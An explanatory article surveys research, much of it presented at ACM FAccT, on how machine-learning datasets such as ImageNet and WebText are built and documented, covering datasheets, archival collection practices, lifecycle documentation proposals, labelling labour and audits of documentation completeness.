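# Dataset documentation and data practices research at the ACM FAccT conference

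## How machine-learning datasets are made and why researchers began to document them

In machine learning, a dataset is a collection of examples that developers use to train or test a model. The examples may be photographs, sentences, medical records or social network posts. Often people, usually paid workers, label each example (this photograph shows a Burmese cat, this post is hateful), a process called annotation. The model learns to reproduce the labels, including any mistakes and prejudices in them. Dataset documentation is a written record of why and how a dataset was made, what it contains and how others should use it. Until the late 2010s, machine learning had no standard form for such a record, and few people in the field discussed the need for one.

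Much of the research on the subject comes from the annual Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. The conference grew out of the FAT/ML workshops, which began in 2014. It became a separate conference called FAT* in 2018 and took the name FAccT in 2021. For its ninth meeting, in Montréal in 2026, it received a record 985 full submissions and accepted 325 (FAccT, 2026).

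### How a dataset comes about

Most datasets are made in the same few steps. Someone picks a source, collects material from it, discards some of it, pays people to label the rest and releases the result, which other people then reuse for their own purposes. The best-known case is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that computer scientists announced in 2009 and arguably the most influential dataset in modern computer vision. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) retraces its construction. Two of the five people who wrote the paper, Li Fei-Fei and Jia Deng, had helped to build ImageNet.

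ImageNet's makers took their list of things to depict from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy. They searched for each noun on several image search engines, in several languages. Only about 10% of the results were correct, so they hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to check them. Each worker saw a concept, its definition and a batch of candidate pictures, and clicked on every picture that contained the thing. A picture went into the dataset once enough workers agreed on it. The resulting dataset had 14,197,122 images under 21,841 concepts.

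Each of those steps involved choices that a later user cannot see by looking at the pictures. WordNet dates from the last century and includes slurs. The makers removed nouns whose dictionary entries carried a warning such as "derogatory", but missed other slurs. Luccioni and Crawford (2024) point out in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* that the makers never specified which search engines they had used. The makers also told workers to ignore anything else in the frame, so a photograph of a desk with a lamp and a laptop on it may carry only one of the three labels that apply. The number of workers who had to agree on a label varied by concept. None of this is unreasonable, but someone who suspects years later that the data caused a model's faults has to reconstruct it all.

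Reuse makes that harder. Luccioni and Crawford count five official versions of ImageNet and at least four unofficial ones, and one popular software library offers 25. The large 2011 release had no fixed set of test pictures, so each team drew its own at random. Two papers that report accuracy "on ImageNet" may not have measured the same thing.

### Datasheets and other records

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took their answer from electronics. They had first circulated the proposal in 2018, and they published the final text in December 2021. Every electronic component, down to the plainest capacitor, comes with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics, its test results and the uses its maker recommends. Engineers need this because real capacitors depart from the textbook ideal in different ways, and a departure that does no harm in one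 circuit can spoil another. Gebru and colleagues wanted every dataset to come with a similar sheet, in the form of answers to questions in seven groups:

- Motivation: who made the dataset, for what purpose, and with whose money.
- Composition: what each example is, how many there are, whether they are a sample of something larger, and whether a reader could identify anyone from them.
- Collection process: how and when the makers gathered the data, what they paid the people who did the work, and whether the people in the data knew and agreed.
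- Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling: what the makers did to the raw material, and whether they kept a copy of it.
- Uses: which tasks the dataset suits and which it does not.
- Distribution: who can get it, and under what licence.
- Maintenance: who looks after it and corrects its errors.

The sheet is for both the creators and the users of a dataset. Gebru and colleagues advise creators to read all the questions before they collect any data, while they can still change their plans, and then to answer each group of questions at the matching stage of the work. Users can read the answers to decide whether the dataset fits their task. Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill in the sheet, because creators would then not have to think about the answers. They also worded the questions to discourage a bare yes or no, so that creators would give users enough information.

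The analogy with electronics is limited because datasets had no standards comparable to those behind a capacitor's datasheet. Those standards come from the International Electrotechnical Commission, which draws on close to 20,000 experts to specify how manufacturers should make and test components. Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet does not verify what is in a dataset, so users have to trust its makers. Their two worked examples, a set of face photographs and a set of film reviews, were also easy cases, chosen largely because the original makers had documented them well enough to answer most of the questions.

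Other formats followed for particular needs. Data statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed for language data in 2018, add details about the speakers, the annotators and the variety of language in the text. Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues presented at FAT* in 2019, describe the trained model instead of the data and include test results by group, such as age or skin type. Data Cards, which Mahima Pushkarna and colleagues at Google presented at FAccT in 2022, arrange information in layers, from a summary for newcomers to more detail for specialists.

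A form of this kind can influence how people make a dataset, but it mainly produces a description. Two other proposals from the conference aim to change how datasets are made. Jo and Gebru argued that machine learning should collect data as archives do, and Hutchinson and colleagues that it should build datasets as engineers build software.

### What authors left out

In *Garbage In, Garbage Out?*, presented at FAT* in January 2020, Geiger, Yu and colleagues (2019) measured how much information authors were leaving out. Their premise was that labelling data for a model is much the same job as content analysis, which social scientists have practised in various forms for a century. Under its rules, researchers write down definitions, train the people who apply them, have several people label the same items independently, measure how often they agree, and then settle the disagreements.

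To see whether machine-learning papers reported any of this, Geiger and colleagues examined papers that trained a classifier on Twitter posts. Most were preprints, and the rest were published papers. Five students read each paper independently and met weekly with the lead researcher to discuss their disagreements. At least two team members then rechecked every answer. Of the 164 papers, only the 74 that had produced new human labels are relevant here.

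| What the paper reported | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the labelling | 56 of 74 | 76% |
| How many people did it | 41 of 74 | 55% |
| Whether several people labelled the same items | 40 of 74 | 54% |
| What instructions they had, if any | 39 of 74 | 53% |
| Training sessions with feedback | 11 of 74 | 15% |
| A link to the labelled data | 8 of 74 | 11% |
| How often labellers agreed, where several labelled the same items | 26 of 37 | 70% |
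| What crowdworkers earned, where the authors used them | 0 of 11 | 0% |

Geiger and colleagues gave papers the benefit of the doubt when counting. They took "we labeled" alone as evidence that a paper's authors had done the labelling, took claims of expertise on trust, and did not check whether links worked. However, authors may have followed practices they did not report, and some omissions matter little. Geiger and colleagues were not much worried when papers did not mention training, since many labelling tasks need none.

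In 34 papers the authors did not make clear whether more than one person had labelled any item, and Geiger and colleagues think it quite likely that nobody had labelled the same item twice independently in those projects. If so, neither the authors nor their readers can tell whether a second person would have given the same answers. The team's own labelling suggests how often answers can differ. Their labellers were students with some training in computing or data science who met weekly to discuss the task, yet in the first round they all gave the same answer only 67% of the time on average, and 38% on the worst question. After the team revised the instructions and went through the papers again, the average rose to 85%.

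The sample covers only papers about tweets, and Geiger and colleagues warn that preprints may not represent the rest of the field. But there were signs of the same habit elsewhere. They cite Bender and Friedman's finding that between 33% and 81% of language-processing papers, depending on where they appeared, did not name the language under study, which was usually English.

### ImageNet's people

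At the same conference, Yang and colleagues reported what they found when they re-examined ImageNet's categories of people. The full dataset had 2,832 such categories, containing about 8.3% of all its images. Most users never saw most of these. The well-known subset, which researchers used for an annual competition, has 1,000 categories, and only three are of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

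Twelve graduate students went through the list and flagged as unsafe every category that was offensive in itself, such as a slur, or that could offend if applied wrongly, such as "orphan" or "Zen Buddhist". They flagged 1,593 of the 2,832 categories. The Art Newspaper (2019) reported that 438 of these were offensive in any context and 1,155 were sensitive.

Many of the remaining 1,239 categories, such as "philanthropist", described something a photograph can't show. Yang and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate, from 1 to 5, how easily they could form a mental image of each category, and only 158 scored 4 or more. The other 1,081 still had pictures, because a search engine always returns something. A search for "Bahamian", for example, tends to return people in traditional Bahamian costume. Workers confirm that the pictures match the label, and the model learns to recognise the costume.

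A classifier can score well on a category despite this problem. Yang and colleagues trained one on 143 of the categories that had passed the first check. It was right 64% of the time on the easily pictured categories and 53% of the time on the hard-to-picture ones. But it reached 89% on "ancient", a hard-to-picture category meaning a person who lived in ancient times. Many of the pictures under that label showed old artefacts and no person, and their colours and shapes made them easy to tell apart from everything else.

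ImageNet's team disabled downloads of the full dataset in January 2019, while the study was under way. In March 2021, ImageNet (2021) announced a new release without the unsafe and hard-to-picture categories, which removed about a million images. The announcement gives the number of deleted categories as 2,702, but the study's figures add up to 2,674, which matches the drop in categories from the old release to the new one.

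The soundness of the remaining 158 categories is open to dispute. Yang and colleagues had doubts themselves. "Daughter" got a perfect 5 for ease of imagining, though nothing in a picture marks a woman or girl as one, and the pictures under "mother" mostly show women holding children. Luccioni and Crawford examined the 2021 release and found that it still contained much objectionable material. They object more fundamentally to sorting people into fixed types by their looks, a problem that filtering cannot fix.

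They also checked who used the corrected version. Of 65 ImageNet-trained models in a large public library, only one did, although developers had trained 20 of the 65 after its release. Another 24 used the 2011 version, which the official site no longer offers, so their developers must have got it from copies elsewhere. The makers of a dataset can correct the original but not the copies, and a record kept only on their website will not reach people who use those copies.

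### Language papers in 2025

Both of those studies describe practice before 2020, when datasheets were new. More recently, in *Applying Data Feminism Principles to Assess Bias in English and Arabic NLP Research*, presented at FAccT, Mayeda, Singh and colleagues (2025) scored a random sample of papers on Arabic and English language processing on how they present datasets. They based the scores on data feminism, an approach that Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein set out in 2020. Under its seven principles, listed in *Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020), researchers should examine who holds power, challenge that power, take emotion and bodily experience seriously, question either-or categories and rankings, draw on many points of view, keep data in context and show whose work went into them. Most papers averaged close to 1 on the five-point scales, but a small group scored very high.

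This study sets a higher standard than the Twitter study and assesses different things. Authors could report every labeller, instruction and agreement rate and still score badly because they had not asked whose language the data represent or who gains from their use. The low scores show that most authors in the sample had little to say about social bias in their data, years after datasheets and data statements had given them sections in which to discuss it. The scores are not evidence that the reporting of labels has failed to improve since 2020.

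Mayeda and colleagues also built a tool to make this easier. Computing for Social Good's *Data Feminism Bias Report Generator* is a prototype web form where an author enters a dataset's source, language and dialect and gets suggestions of biases already on file for similar material. The fullest entries so far are for Reddit and Wikipedia, and for Arabic and Chinese. Gebru and colleagues had ruled out automatic datasheets because they wanted dataset creators to do the thinking. The form's designers hope that authors who now write nothing about bias will write something if they are given a draft.

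## The case for collecting data as archives do

Jo and Gebru (2020), in *Lessons from Archives*, argued that machine learning needed better ways of choosing its data as well as describing it, and that it could borrow them from archives. Archives have collected records of people for thousands of years, and archivists have long argued over whose papers to keep, who may read them and who should decide. Jo and Gebru applied the comparison to sociocultural data, meaning text, images and other records of people and their cultures.

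### Bias before sampling

Jo and Gebru argue that two kinds of bias arise before anyone collects a dataset. The first, historical bias, comes from inequality in the world, which accurate records reflect. Many countries have had few or no women presidents, for example, so an accurate collection of text about presidents will mostly concern men. The second, representational bias, is the gap between the world and the part of it that exists in digital form. Women in the United Arab Emirates face social stigma for photographing their faces, so fewer such pictures exist than the number of women would suggest. Records can also be destroyed, as when Gestapo officers burned theirs at the end of the Second World War.

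A developer who downloads whatever is available inherits both kinds of bias. The usual remedies, such as resampling the data or giving some examples more weight, come after collection and can't add material that the collector left out. For example, counting each photograph of an Emirati woman ten times doesn't add any new photographs. Jo and Gebru conclude that someone has to intervene earlier, when choosing the material.

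This argument works better for representational bias than for historical bias. A collector can find photographs that a dataset is missing, but not photographs of women presidents if no woman has held the office. The collector then has to decide whether the dataset should reflect the historical record or counterbalance it, and reweighting may be a good way to counterbalance it.

Jo and Gebru distinguish laissez-faire collection, which takes whatever is easily available with little review, from interventionist collection, which selects material according to a stated purpose and reviews it before including it. They treat these as two ends of a scale and do not think one point on it suits every project, but they thought language and image research was too close to the laissez-faire end. Going by titles alone, they counted at least 7 papers on Twitter, 5 more on social media and 9 on online news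 at one 2019 language-processing conference. Professionally edited sources don't solve the problem either, because newspaper editors choose stories to keep their readers, without considering what a model will learn from them.

### Five practices to borrow

Jo and Gebru matched five concerns in machine learning with something archives already do.

Jo and Gebru recommend mission statements as a way to make datasets more inclusive. An archive first declares what it exists to collect, then looks for it. The Schlesinger Library at Radcliffe documents women's lives. Archives needed this discipline too, because they mostly kept the papers of governments and elites until social historians changed the field in the 1960s. A public statement also tells outsiders what they could contribute. Their example is an image dataset whose mission is to collect pictures of women in various occupations, and anyone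 could add to it. Collecting this way costs more, takes longer and requires people who know the subject.

Jo and Gebru's model for consent is the community archive, which belongs to the people it documents. More than a million people reportedly take part in community archiving in Britain. Their most developed example is Mukurtu, a content management system for indigenous communities. Members upload their own material, describe it in their own vocabulary, flag what is sensitive and set rules for who may see, use or circulate it. Crowdworkers who label machine-learning data usually pick from a fixed list that researchers wrote, and such lists go out of date. The 1860 United States census offered three racial categories and the 1890 census eight, including "Quadroon" and "Octoroon". People consent when they contribute to Mukurtu, but web scraping has no step at which they could consent, so a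 developer could not simply add Mukurtu's settings to a scraped dataset. Critics of community archives also complain that quality falls as more people contribute.

Careful collection is expensive, which favours large institutions. Libraries and archives address this by forming consortia to share purchases, storage and holdings. An international coalition of these consortia had more than 170 members by 2003. In their discussion of power, Jo and Gebru suggest similar consortia for data. They acknowledge that critics in the 1990s and 2000s blamed consortia for bureaucracy and delay, and that members that paid more could gain more influence. Unlike libraries, technology companies also have a financial reason to stay out, because their data is worth money to them.

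The lesson on transparency came partly from an interview with archivists at the Hoover Archives at Stanford, who described a process with four levels:

1. Mission statement: the topics the archive exists to document.
2. Collection development policy: what the archive does and does not collect, and where and how staff should look for it.
3. Appraisal: whether a particular body of material is worth keeping, given the mission, its rarity, the authenticity of its provenance and its value to future generations.
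4. Processing: staff go through the material by folder or document, index it, and discard what is irrelevant or too private.

In archives, committees handle mission and policy, while professional curators and processors do the appraisal and indexing. Archivists record their decisions as they make them, including what they rejected and why. With such a record, later users of ImageNet would have known which search engines its makers used.

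The last lesson, on ethics and privacy, concerns enforcement. Professional bodies for archivists have codes of conduct, and some have panels that hear complaints case by case and can expel a member. Because these bodies are independent of employers, an archivist pressed to lower their standards can cite the code of conduct. Jo and Gebru think this could work in machine learning if data collection became a full-time profession with its own membership organisations, which would be a large change. Expulsion matters little to an engineer who collects data for a few weeks between other tasks. Jo and Gebru also admit that even archives may not have found a foolproof method.

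### WebText

To show what would change in practice, Jo and Gebru reworked the training data of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. OpenAI had built the dataset, WebText, from pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three net upvotes. WebText contained 8 million documents, or about 40 GB of text. OpenAI removed Wikipedia pages, which would have complicated testing, and used a blocklist to skip sections of Reddit with sexually explicit or offensive content.

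OpenAI's stated aim was a large, varied, good-quality collection from which a model could learn many language tasks. Jo and Gebru infer that OpenAI also chose this data because it was cheap and quick to get, recent, and similar to the web text that researchers use for testing, and because Reddit was so familiar in the field that nobody would ask for a justification. They do not call this negligent, since OpenAI was running a research experiment. But a 2013 survey had found that American Reddit users were more likely to be male, urban and in their late teens or twenties, and the links reflect what such people discuss. Upvotes are also a doubtful measure of quality, partly because bots cast some of them.

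WebText was never public, but Jo and Gebru write a mission statement for it as if it were. The statement gives the dataset's source and size, and describes its purpose as gathering a large amount of natural language, across many contexts and domains, to optimise GPT-2's performance. It limits the dataset to research on language models and excludes commercial use. It describes WebText as "completely non-interventionist" apart from the upvote threshold and the removal of Wikipedia, and plans for growth through further scraping of Reddit.

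This statement would not change the documents in WebText, but it would serve as a warning to companies against building products on the dataset. It also omits the blocklist, which Jo and Gebru describe before presenting the statement. The people who made the choices about the dataset are better placed to list them, preferably as they make them.

The more ambitious part is a second dataset to complement the first. Its mission would be to collect the English of people in the United States who seldom write online, with a focus on colloquial speech across class, education, age and immigration status. A collection policy would list the gaps to fill: older generations, women, rural areas, places with poor internet access, and immigrant neighbourhoods. Staff would first look for community archives with suitable material, then send recording kits or interviewers to places those archives don't cover,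 and gather oral histories. A committee with outside experts would rule on sensitive or extremist material, and full-time staff would work under a code of ethics.

Jo and Gebru give no budget or target size for this. An hour of interview at 150 words a minute produces about 50 kilobytes of text, so matching WebText's 40 GB would take about 800,000 hours of recording. Interviews could complement WebText without matching its size, but a much smaller collection might have little effect on a model trained on both.

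### The case for taking what is there

Cost is therefore the first argument for laissez-faire collection. Performance is another. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), who are critics of large datasets, report that models built on the transformer, the network design behind GPT-2, kept improving as developers made them larger and gave them more data. Training on plain text also reduces the need for labelled examples. In one case they cite, a system that used an earlier language model needed only 1% of the labelled examples to perform as well as a system without it did with 10%. By 2020 OpenAI was training GPT-3 on 570 GB of data, about fourteen times the size of WebText.

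Scraping also gives broader coverage, because it picks up subjects and styles that no committee would think to list. This matters for a model that people will use for many different tasks. Curators have blind spots too, as seen in the older archives.

Jo and Gebru accept much of this. They say that full-time staff and detailed records are costly at the scale of machine learning, and that further studies would have to show how well the methods transfer. They note that companies fund much of the work and want data about their customers, whereas archives exist to preserve culture. They also concede that selective collection concentrates power in the curators, who may be swayed by political or social pressure. They answer that review by several people at several levels still spreads power more widely than having one engineer compile a dataset alone. That comparison is fair for an engineer working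 alone, but WebText's engineers had in effect left much of the selection to Reddit's voters, who were numerous, though unrepresentative.

Bender and colleagues dispute the claim that scraping more of the web makes a dataset more representative. In a 2016 survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors put women and girls at between 8.8% and 15%. More scraping does not correct this if the filters favour the same people. OpenAI filtered the web pages for GPT-3 with a classifier trained to keep those that most resembled Wikipedia, a collection of books and WebText, which was built from pages linked on Reddit. The preferences of Reddit's users in the 2010s therefore carried over into a much larger dataset. Google's C4 dataset excluded every page containing any of about 400 "bad words", most of them related to sex. Bender and colleagues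 predicted that this would also remove pages written by and for LGBTQ people. In *An archival perspective on pretraining data*, Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues (2024) cite a later audit which found that the filter disproportionately removed text mentioning sexual minorities and text in African American English, and still let harmful language through. They regard such filters as appraisal, the archivist's decision about what is worth keeping, which developers automate and seldom explain.

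Bender and colleagues, citing Jo and Gebru, proposed that dataset makers budget for documentation at the start and collect only as much data as that budget covers. The researchers argued that makers who collect first and plan to document later build up "documentation debt" and end up with a dataset that is undocumented and too large to document afterwards.

How strict this rule is depends on what counts as documentation. If someone must have read every item, the rule excludes practically every language model since GPT-2. If it is enough to record the sources, the filters and the reasons for them, size is a much smaller obstacle. Desai and colleagues list one dataset, Dolma, whose makers documented many of their appraisal decisions even though it holds 5.4 terabytes, about 135 times as much as WebText. The looser reading is therefore achievable, but users learn how the makers chose the text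 and much less about what is in it. Under the stricter reading, developers would have to give up performance that their competitors will keep, and Bender and colleagues offer no way to make them do so.

### A shared plan for language data

The nearest thing to Jo and Gebru's consortium came out of BigScience, a year-long workshop in which over 1,000 people from 60 countries set out to train a multilingual language model. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) describes the plan that the workshop's data governance group drew up. The plan has six kinds of participant. Rights-holders are the people and organisations who wrote the text or whom it concerns. Providers, such as a publisher or a web archive, bring data in. Hosts around the world store it, and modelers train models on it. Helpers are lawyers and advocacy groups.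 A Data Stewardship Organization brings them together, supplies a standard licence for those who cannot write their own, and keeps track of how different licences combine.

A data provider may set conditions, such as allowing only research use, and the host must pass these on to the modeler along with any of its own. Someone who finds their private information or commercial property in the data, without having agreed to its inclusion, can ask the host to remove it. Removal is effective only if no stray copies remain, so modelers sign an agreement not to redistribute the data and may have to download a fresh version after a fixed time. Old copies of ImageNet stayed in use, which these terms should prevent.

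The plan gives people less control than Mukurtu does. Mukurtu contributors decide before anything goes in, whereas many people whose writing reaches a BigScience host would have to discover it there and then object. Deleting a document also doesn't change a model already trained on it. Jernite and colleagues found that one of the hardest tasks was drafting agreements that respected both the copyright in the data and the laws of every institution's region. The workshop produced ROOTS, a dataset with 1.6 terabytes of text in 59 languages. According to Desai and colleagues, anyone can search it with a purpose-built tool, large parts can be downloaded, and the full corpus is available on request. Downloads make the promise of removal hard to keep, because every recipient would also have to delete their copy of a removed document.

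### Scoring datasets by a curator's standards

In *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens*, Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues (2024) took up Jo and Gebru's call differently, by turning principles from archives and data curation into a scoring sheet. They tried it on datasets from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that has had a separate track for datasets since 2021. The sheet's five groups of criteria cover scope, ethics and reflection, the steps of collection and labelling, data quality, and data management. For each criterion, raters first decide whether the documentation passes a minimum standard, then judge whether it meets a standard of excellence fully, partly or not at all.

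*The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024), by the same team, expanded the assessment from the original 25 datasets to 60, ending with a round of 30 new ones. On the scale for agreement between raters, 1 is perfect, 0 is random and 0.75 or above counts as excellent.

| | First study | Final round of the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 25 | 30 |
| Criteria | 19 | 18 |
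| Raters per dataset | 3 | 2 |
| Agreement | 0.45 to 0.89 | median 0.90 |

In the first study, raters disagreed on 32% of scores in the training round and 7% in the last. Bhardwaj and colleagues cannot tell how much of the drop came from clearer instructions and how much from practice. In the last round, the raters also read one another's assessments and could change their own, which probably reduced disagreement too.

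Some of the trouble was vocabulary. To an engineer, "reliable" data is accurate and consistently available, while to an archivist a reliable record is one that can stand for the facts it describes. Three raters scored one dataset's plans for staying reliable in future use, and each gave a different score. The rater who gave full marks cited its permanent identifier and maintenance plan, which would keep the dataset findable but do not show that it can stand for the facts it describes. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that people need training to use the sheet, and that this may be a lot to ask of machine-learning researchers. An experienced rater needs about an hour to assess each dataset.

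All of the final 30 datasets met the minimum standard for explaining their purpose, suitability to that purpose and reliability. The three criteria on collecting, processing and labelling data each had a 93% pass rate. No dataset passed on context awareness or environmental footprint. The best dataset passed 86% of the criteria and the worst 39%.

The two zeros are less serious than they sound, because both criteria required something that is not customary in machine learning or among Jo and Gebru's five lessons. To pass on context awareness, a dataset's makers had to include a dedicated statement about how their own position and outlook had shaped it. To pass on environmental footprint, they had to give a figure. The reliability scores are more informative. Makers met the minimum standard by describing what their data represented, such as the videos their screen captures came from, but they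 often gave others no way to check this, for instance by watching the videos.

NeurIPS authors do better when compared with other scientists. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) covers 232 papers from the same track and years. About 58% of them discussed social concerns, against 12% of papers in journals devoted to scientific data, and 65% discussed limits on how far the data generalises, against 8% in those journals.

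Bhardwaj and colleagues found no improvement over time. The median share of minimum standards that a dataset met fell from 78% for 2021 to 67% for 2022 and 61% for 2023, and the use of datasheets or similar forms fell from 80% to 50%. The decline could be chance, since there were only ten datasets a year, but the scores show no sign of benefit from the documentation rules that NeurIPS was tightening over the same period. All these scores measure documentation, so a team that chose its material carefully but wrote little about it would score badly. Neither study tested whether datasets with higher scores produce better or fairer models.

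NeurIPS has since gone further with its rules. *Croissant Baker* (2026) reports that 426 of the 497 papers accepted to the 2025 track (86%) had a retrievable description of their data in Croissant, a standard machine-readable format. Of the other 71, 69 had no public link to a dataset. Compliance is clearly possible when a conference requires it and software can check it. But *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) criticizes the conference's policies for still focusing mostly on descriptive metadata. The count of Croissant files also does not measure whether authors explained why they chose one source over another or what they left out.

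## The case for building datasets as engineers build software

Jo and Gebru wanted machine learning researchers to choose their data more carefully. A year later, at FAccT 2021, Hutchinson, Smart and six colleagues at Google called for documenting a dataset's whole life, from the decision that someone needs data to the decision to delete it. Their paper, *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, based this approach on software engineering, which already has standard documents for each stage of a project.

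### Why data work goes unrecorded

Hutchinson and colleagues compare datasets to infrastructure such as networks and data centres, which people take for granted until something breaks. A benchmark, a dataset on which many teams test their models, becomes more useful as more teams adopt it, because they can compare results. But whoever builds the best-scoring model gets the credit, and few people get any for collecting, cleaning and correcting the data.

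The low status of data work leads to poor documentation, because nobody rewards the writing and everyone treats the benchmark as a fixed object that needs no explaining. Poor documentation then lowers the status further, since outsiders cannot see how much judgement and labour went into the data. Hutchinson and colleagues hope to reverse this cycle by making the work visible. They also want courses, prizes and conferences for data work, and they endorse Jo and Gebru's call for a data specialism. These rewards may have to come before better documentation, since someone must value the work enough to pay for documenting it.

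Hutchinson and colleagues treat dataset building as engineering rather than science because people build datasets for a purpose and should judge them by how well they serve it. A dataset is also a model of reality that leaves things out, like the models engineers test before they build. The researchers therefore advise users to treat a dataset as "guilty until proven innocent".

Hutchinson and colleagues divide accountability into three phases. First, the people responsible give information about what they did. Then a forum, which might consist of colleagues, auditors or members of the public, discusses it and asks for more. Finally, the forum imposes consequences. Their proposal mainly concerns the information phase. They recommend audits and reviews for the discussion phase, but they say little about who could penalise a careless team and do not cover legal liability.

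### Five documents and an invented example

When many people work on a dataset, each can blame someone else for its faults. Hutchinson and colleagues therefore split the work into five stages, each with its own document and its own group of people responsible for it.

| Stage | Document | Key people | Main questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Requirements specification | Requirements owner, stakeholders, reviewer | Who needs data, and for what? What properties must it have? |
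| Design | Design document | Design owner, subject experts, reviewer | Would an existing dataset do? If not, how will the team meet the requirements, and with what trade-offs? |
| Implementation | Implementation diary | Implementation owner, collectors and labellers | How did the team carry out the design, and why that way? What did nobody foresee? |
| Testing | Testing report | Data scientist, adversarial tester | Does the dataset meet its requirements? Is it safe to use? |
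| Maintenance | Maintenance plan | Maintainer, funder, people who report errors or contest the data | How will the maintainer find and fix errors and outdated material? |

As an invented example, suppose a hospital wants skin photographs to train a model that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

The requirements owner, a dermatologist, consults family doctors, specialists and patients. The specification requires 10,000 photographs, at least 2,000 of them of dark skin, with written consent from every patient and a biopsy result for every melanoma. The model should help family doctors decide whom to refer, and it should not be used in place of a biopsy. Family doctors want phone pictures, because that is what they will take, while specialists want sharp clinic pictures. The owner decides on half of each and records the disagreement, as Hutchinson and colleagues recommend, so that later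 readers can see whose needs prevailed.

The design document covers how the team will meet the requirements. In software, for example, a sorted list is a requirement and the choice of sorting method is a design decision. Separating requirements from design makes it harder for a team to write requirements to fit the data it already has. In this example, the design owner finds an existing collection, rejects it because nearly all its photographs show light skin, and recruits four clinics instead. Doctors seldom take biopsies of moles that look harmless, so three dermatologists will label those by majority vote. The trade-off is that the "harmless" labels will be less certain than the "melanoma" ones.

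The diary works like the comments programmers leave in their code. Computer logs can often show what a team did, so the entries should focus on why. In one entry, the team explains that it dropped a month of pictures from one clinic because a new camera had tinted them blue. In another, it says it added a "cannot tell" label after the dermatologists kept disagreeing about blurred photographs.

Testing has two main parts. In requirements testing, the data scientist checks the dataset against each requirement, ideally with a plain pass or fail. The dataset's total of 10,000 photographs passes, but only 1,400 show dark skin, so the dataset fails the skin-tone requirement. It meets the consent requirement only if the team kept the forms. If the specification had asked only for "diverse" patients, the data scientist could not have tested that requirement, a sign that it was too vague.

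In adversarial testing, a tester acts as an attacker and looks for harms the requirements don't cover. Here the tester notices that most of the melanoma photographs include a ruler, because doctors measure the moles that worry them. A model could score well by learning to detect rulers. The tester also finds tattoos that could identify patients. The team goes back to the design stage, crops the pictures and recruits a fifth clinic to supply the missing 600. Hutchinson and colleagues expect such backtracking and describe the stages as a cycle.

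The maintenance plan names a data manager and a funding source. The manager will correct a label when a later biopsy contradicts it, check each year whether the pictures still resemble those from current phones, and replace ageing storage software before it fails. Patients may withdraw, so the hospital will not let copies circulate. Hutchinson and colleagues advise tight control over sharing when people may need to contest the data, because old copies stay in use, as ImageNet's did.

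They add that a team should not create a dataset if it can neither afford to maintain it nor accept the risks of leaving it unmaintained. This rule would allow a collection of cat pictures to go unmaintained, but it would stop the hospital from creating its dataset if its only funding were a two-year grant. The rule is sensible but easy to evade, because a team can estimate the cost of maintenance fairly well but the risks of neglect hardly at all, and an eager team will guess that the risks are small.

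Hutchinson and colleagues supply templates for the requirements, design and testing documents. One template includes a question about sharing data with other teams "within Google", which reflects the kind of organisation they had in mind. At a small laboratory, one student might fill most of the roles in the table, and designers who review their own work provide little check on it. Hutchinson and colleagues presented the proposal without a trial and called for more evidence on its costs and benefits.

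### Whose decisions the record leaves out

At the same conference, Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2021) objected in *Documenting Computer Vision Datasets* that documentation also needs to record who had power over whom. Alex Hanna, then at Google, worked on both papers. Miceli and colleagues had spent several weeks in 2019 observing two companies that label images for clients, one in Buenos Aires that employs young people from slums and one in Sofia that works with refugees from the Middle East. They also drew on thirty interviews with workers, managers and computer vision practitioners.

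One client ordered photographs of faces in five ethnic groups: Caucasian, African, Middle Eastern, Latin American and Asian. The founder of the Sofia company thought the categories "very debatable", but managers passed on the instructions and workers collected the faces. A design document could list the five categories and the client's reasons for them, but it would probably not mention that nobody who did the work had a say in choosing them. Miceli and colleagues argue that pay and conditions also leave workers poorly placed to question an engineer's instructions. In Buenos Aires most data workers did four-hour shifts at the minimum wage, while the contractors in Sofia earned a fee for each picture or annotation. Miceli and colleagues argue that a datasheet's question about how much workers earned doesn't capture how hard it is for them to object.

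They propose that clients, managers and workers document a dataset together and examine what each of them takes for granted. The interviews also show why that would be hard. At the Buenos Aires company, a checker recorded each mistake and the worker responsible for it, even when the team had fixed the mistake before the client saw it. An implementation diary could also be used to track workers' mistakes, and a labeller who fears losing their job is unlikely to write in it that the instructions make no sense. But records can also protect the weaker party. The Sofia company kept written agreements so that clients could not make new demands later.

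Hutchinson and colleagues call dataset work political, and they include labellers in the diary and critics in maintenance. But they assume that people will be free to speak up. The fieldwork by Miceli and colleagues shows that some are not, though it can't show how common this is. They caution that their findings apply only to the companies and people they studied, and they began their observations with a different research question. They also did not test whether a fuller record of working conditions leads to better labels.

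### What the makers of popular datasets write down

Few organisations publish their internal design documents, so researchers have mostly counted what is available to users. In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) took the 25 most popular datasets from each of four public repositories: Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UC Irvine Machine Learning Repository. They read each dataset's download page and marked each piece of information as present or absent. The first version of the study came out in 2023.

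| Information on the download page | Datasets out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Tasks for which people have already used the data | 95 |
| What each example is | 92 |
| Recommended uses | 62 |
| Why the makers created the dataset | 57 |
| How they collected the data | 53 |
| How they sampled, cleaned or labelled it | 39 |
| Who collected it and what they earned | 8 |
| Uses to avoid | 2 |
| A list of corrections | 0 |
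| What happens to older versions | 0 |

Only two of the 38 datasets about people came with information on consent. The makers had described what users need to start work, but much less of what they need to judge the data. Implementation and maintenance were the least documented stages of the lifecycle.

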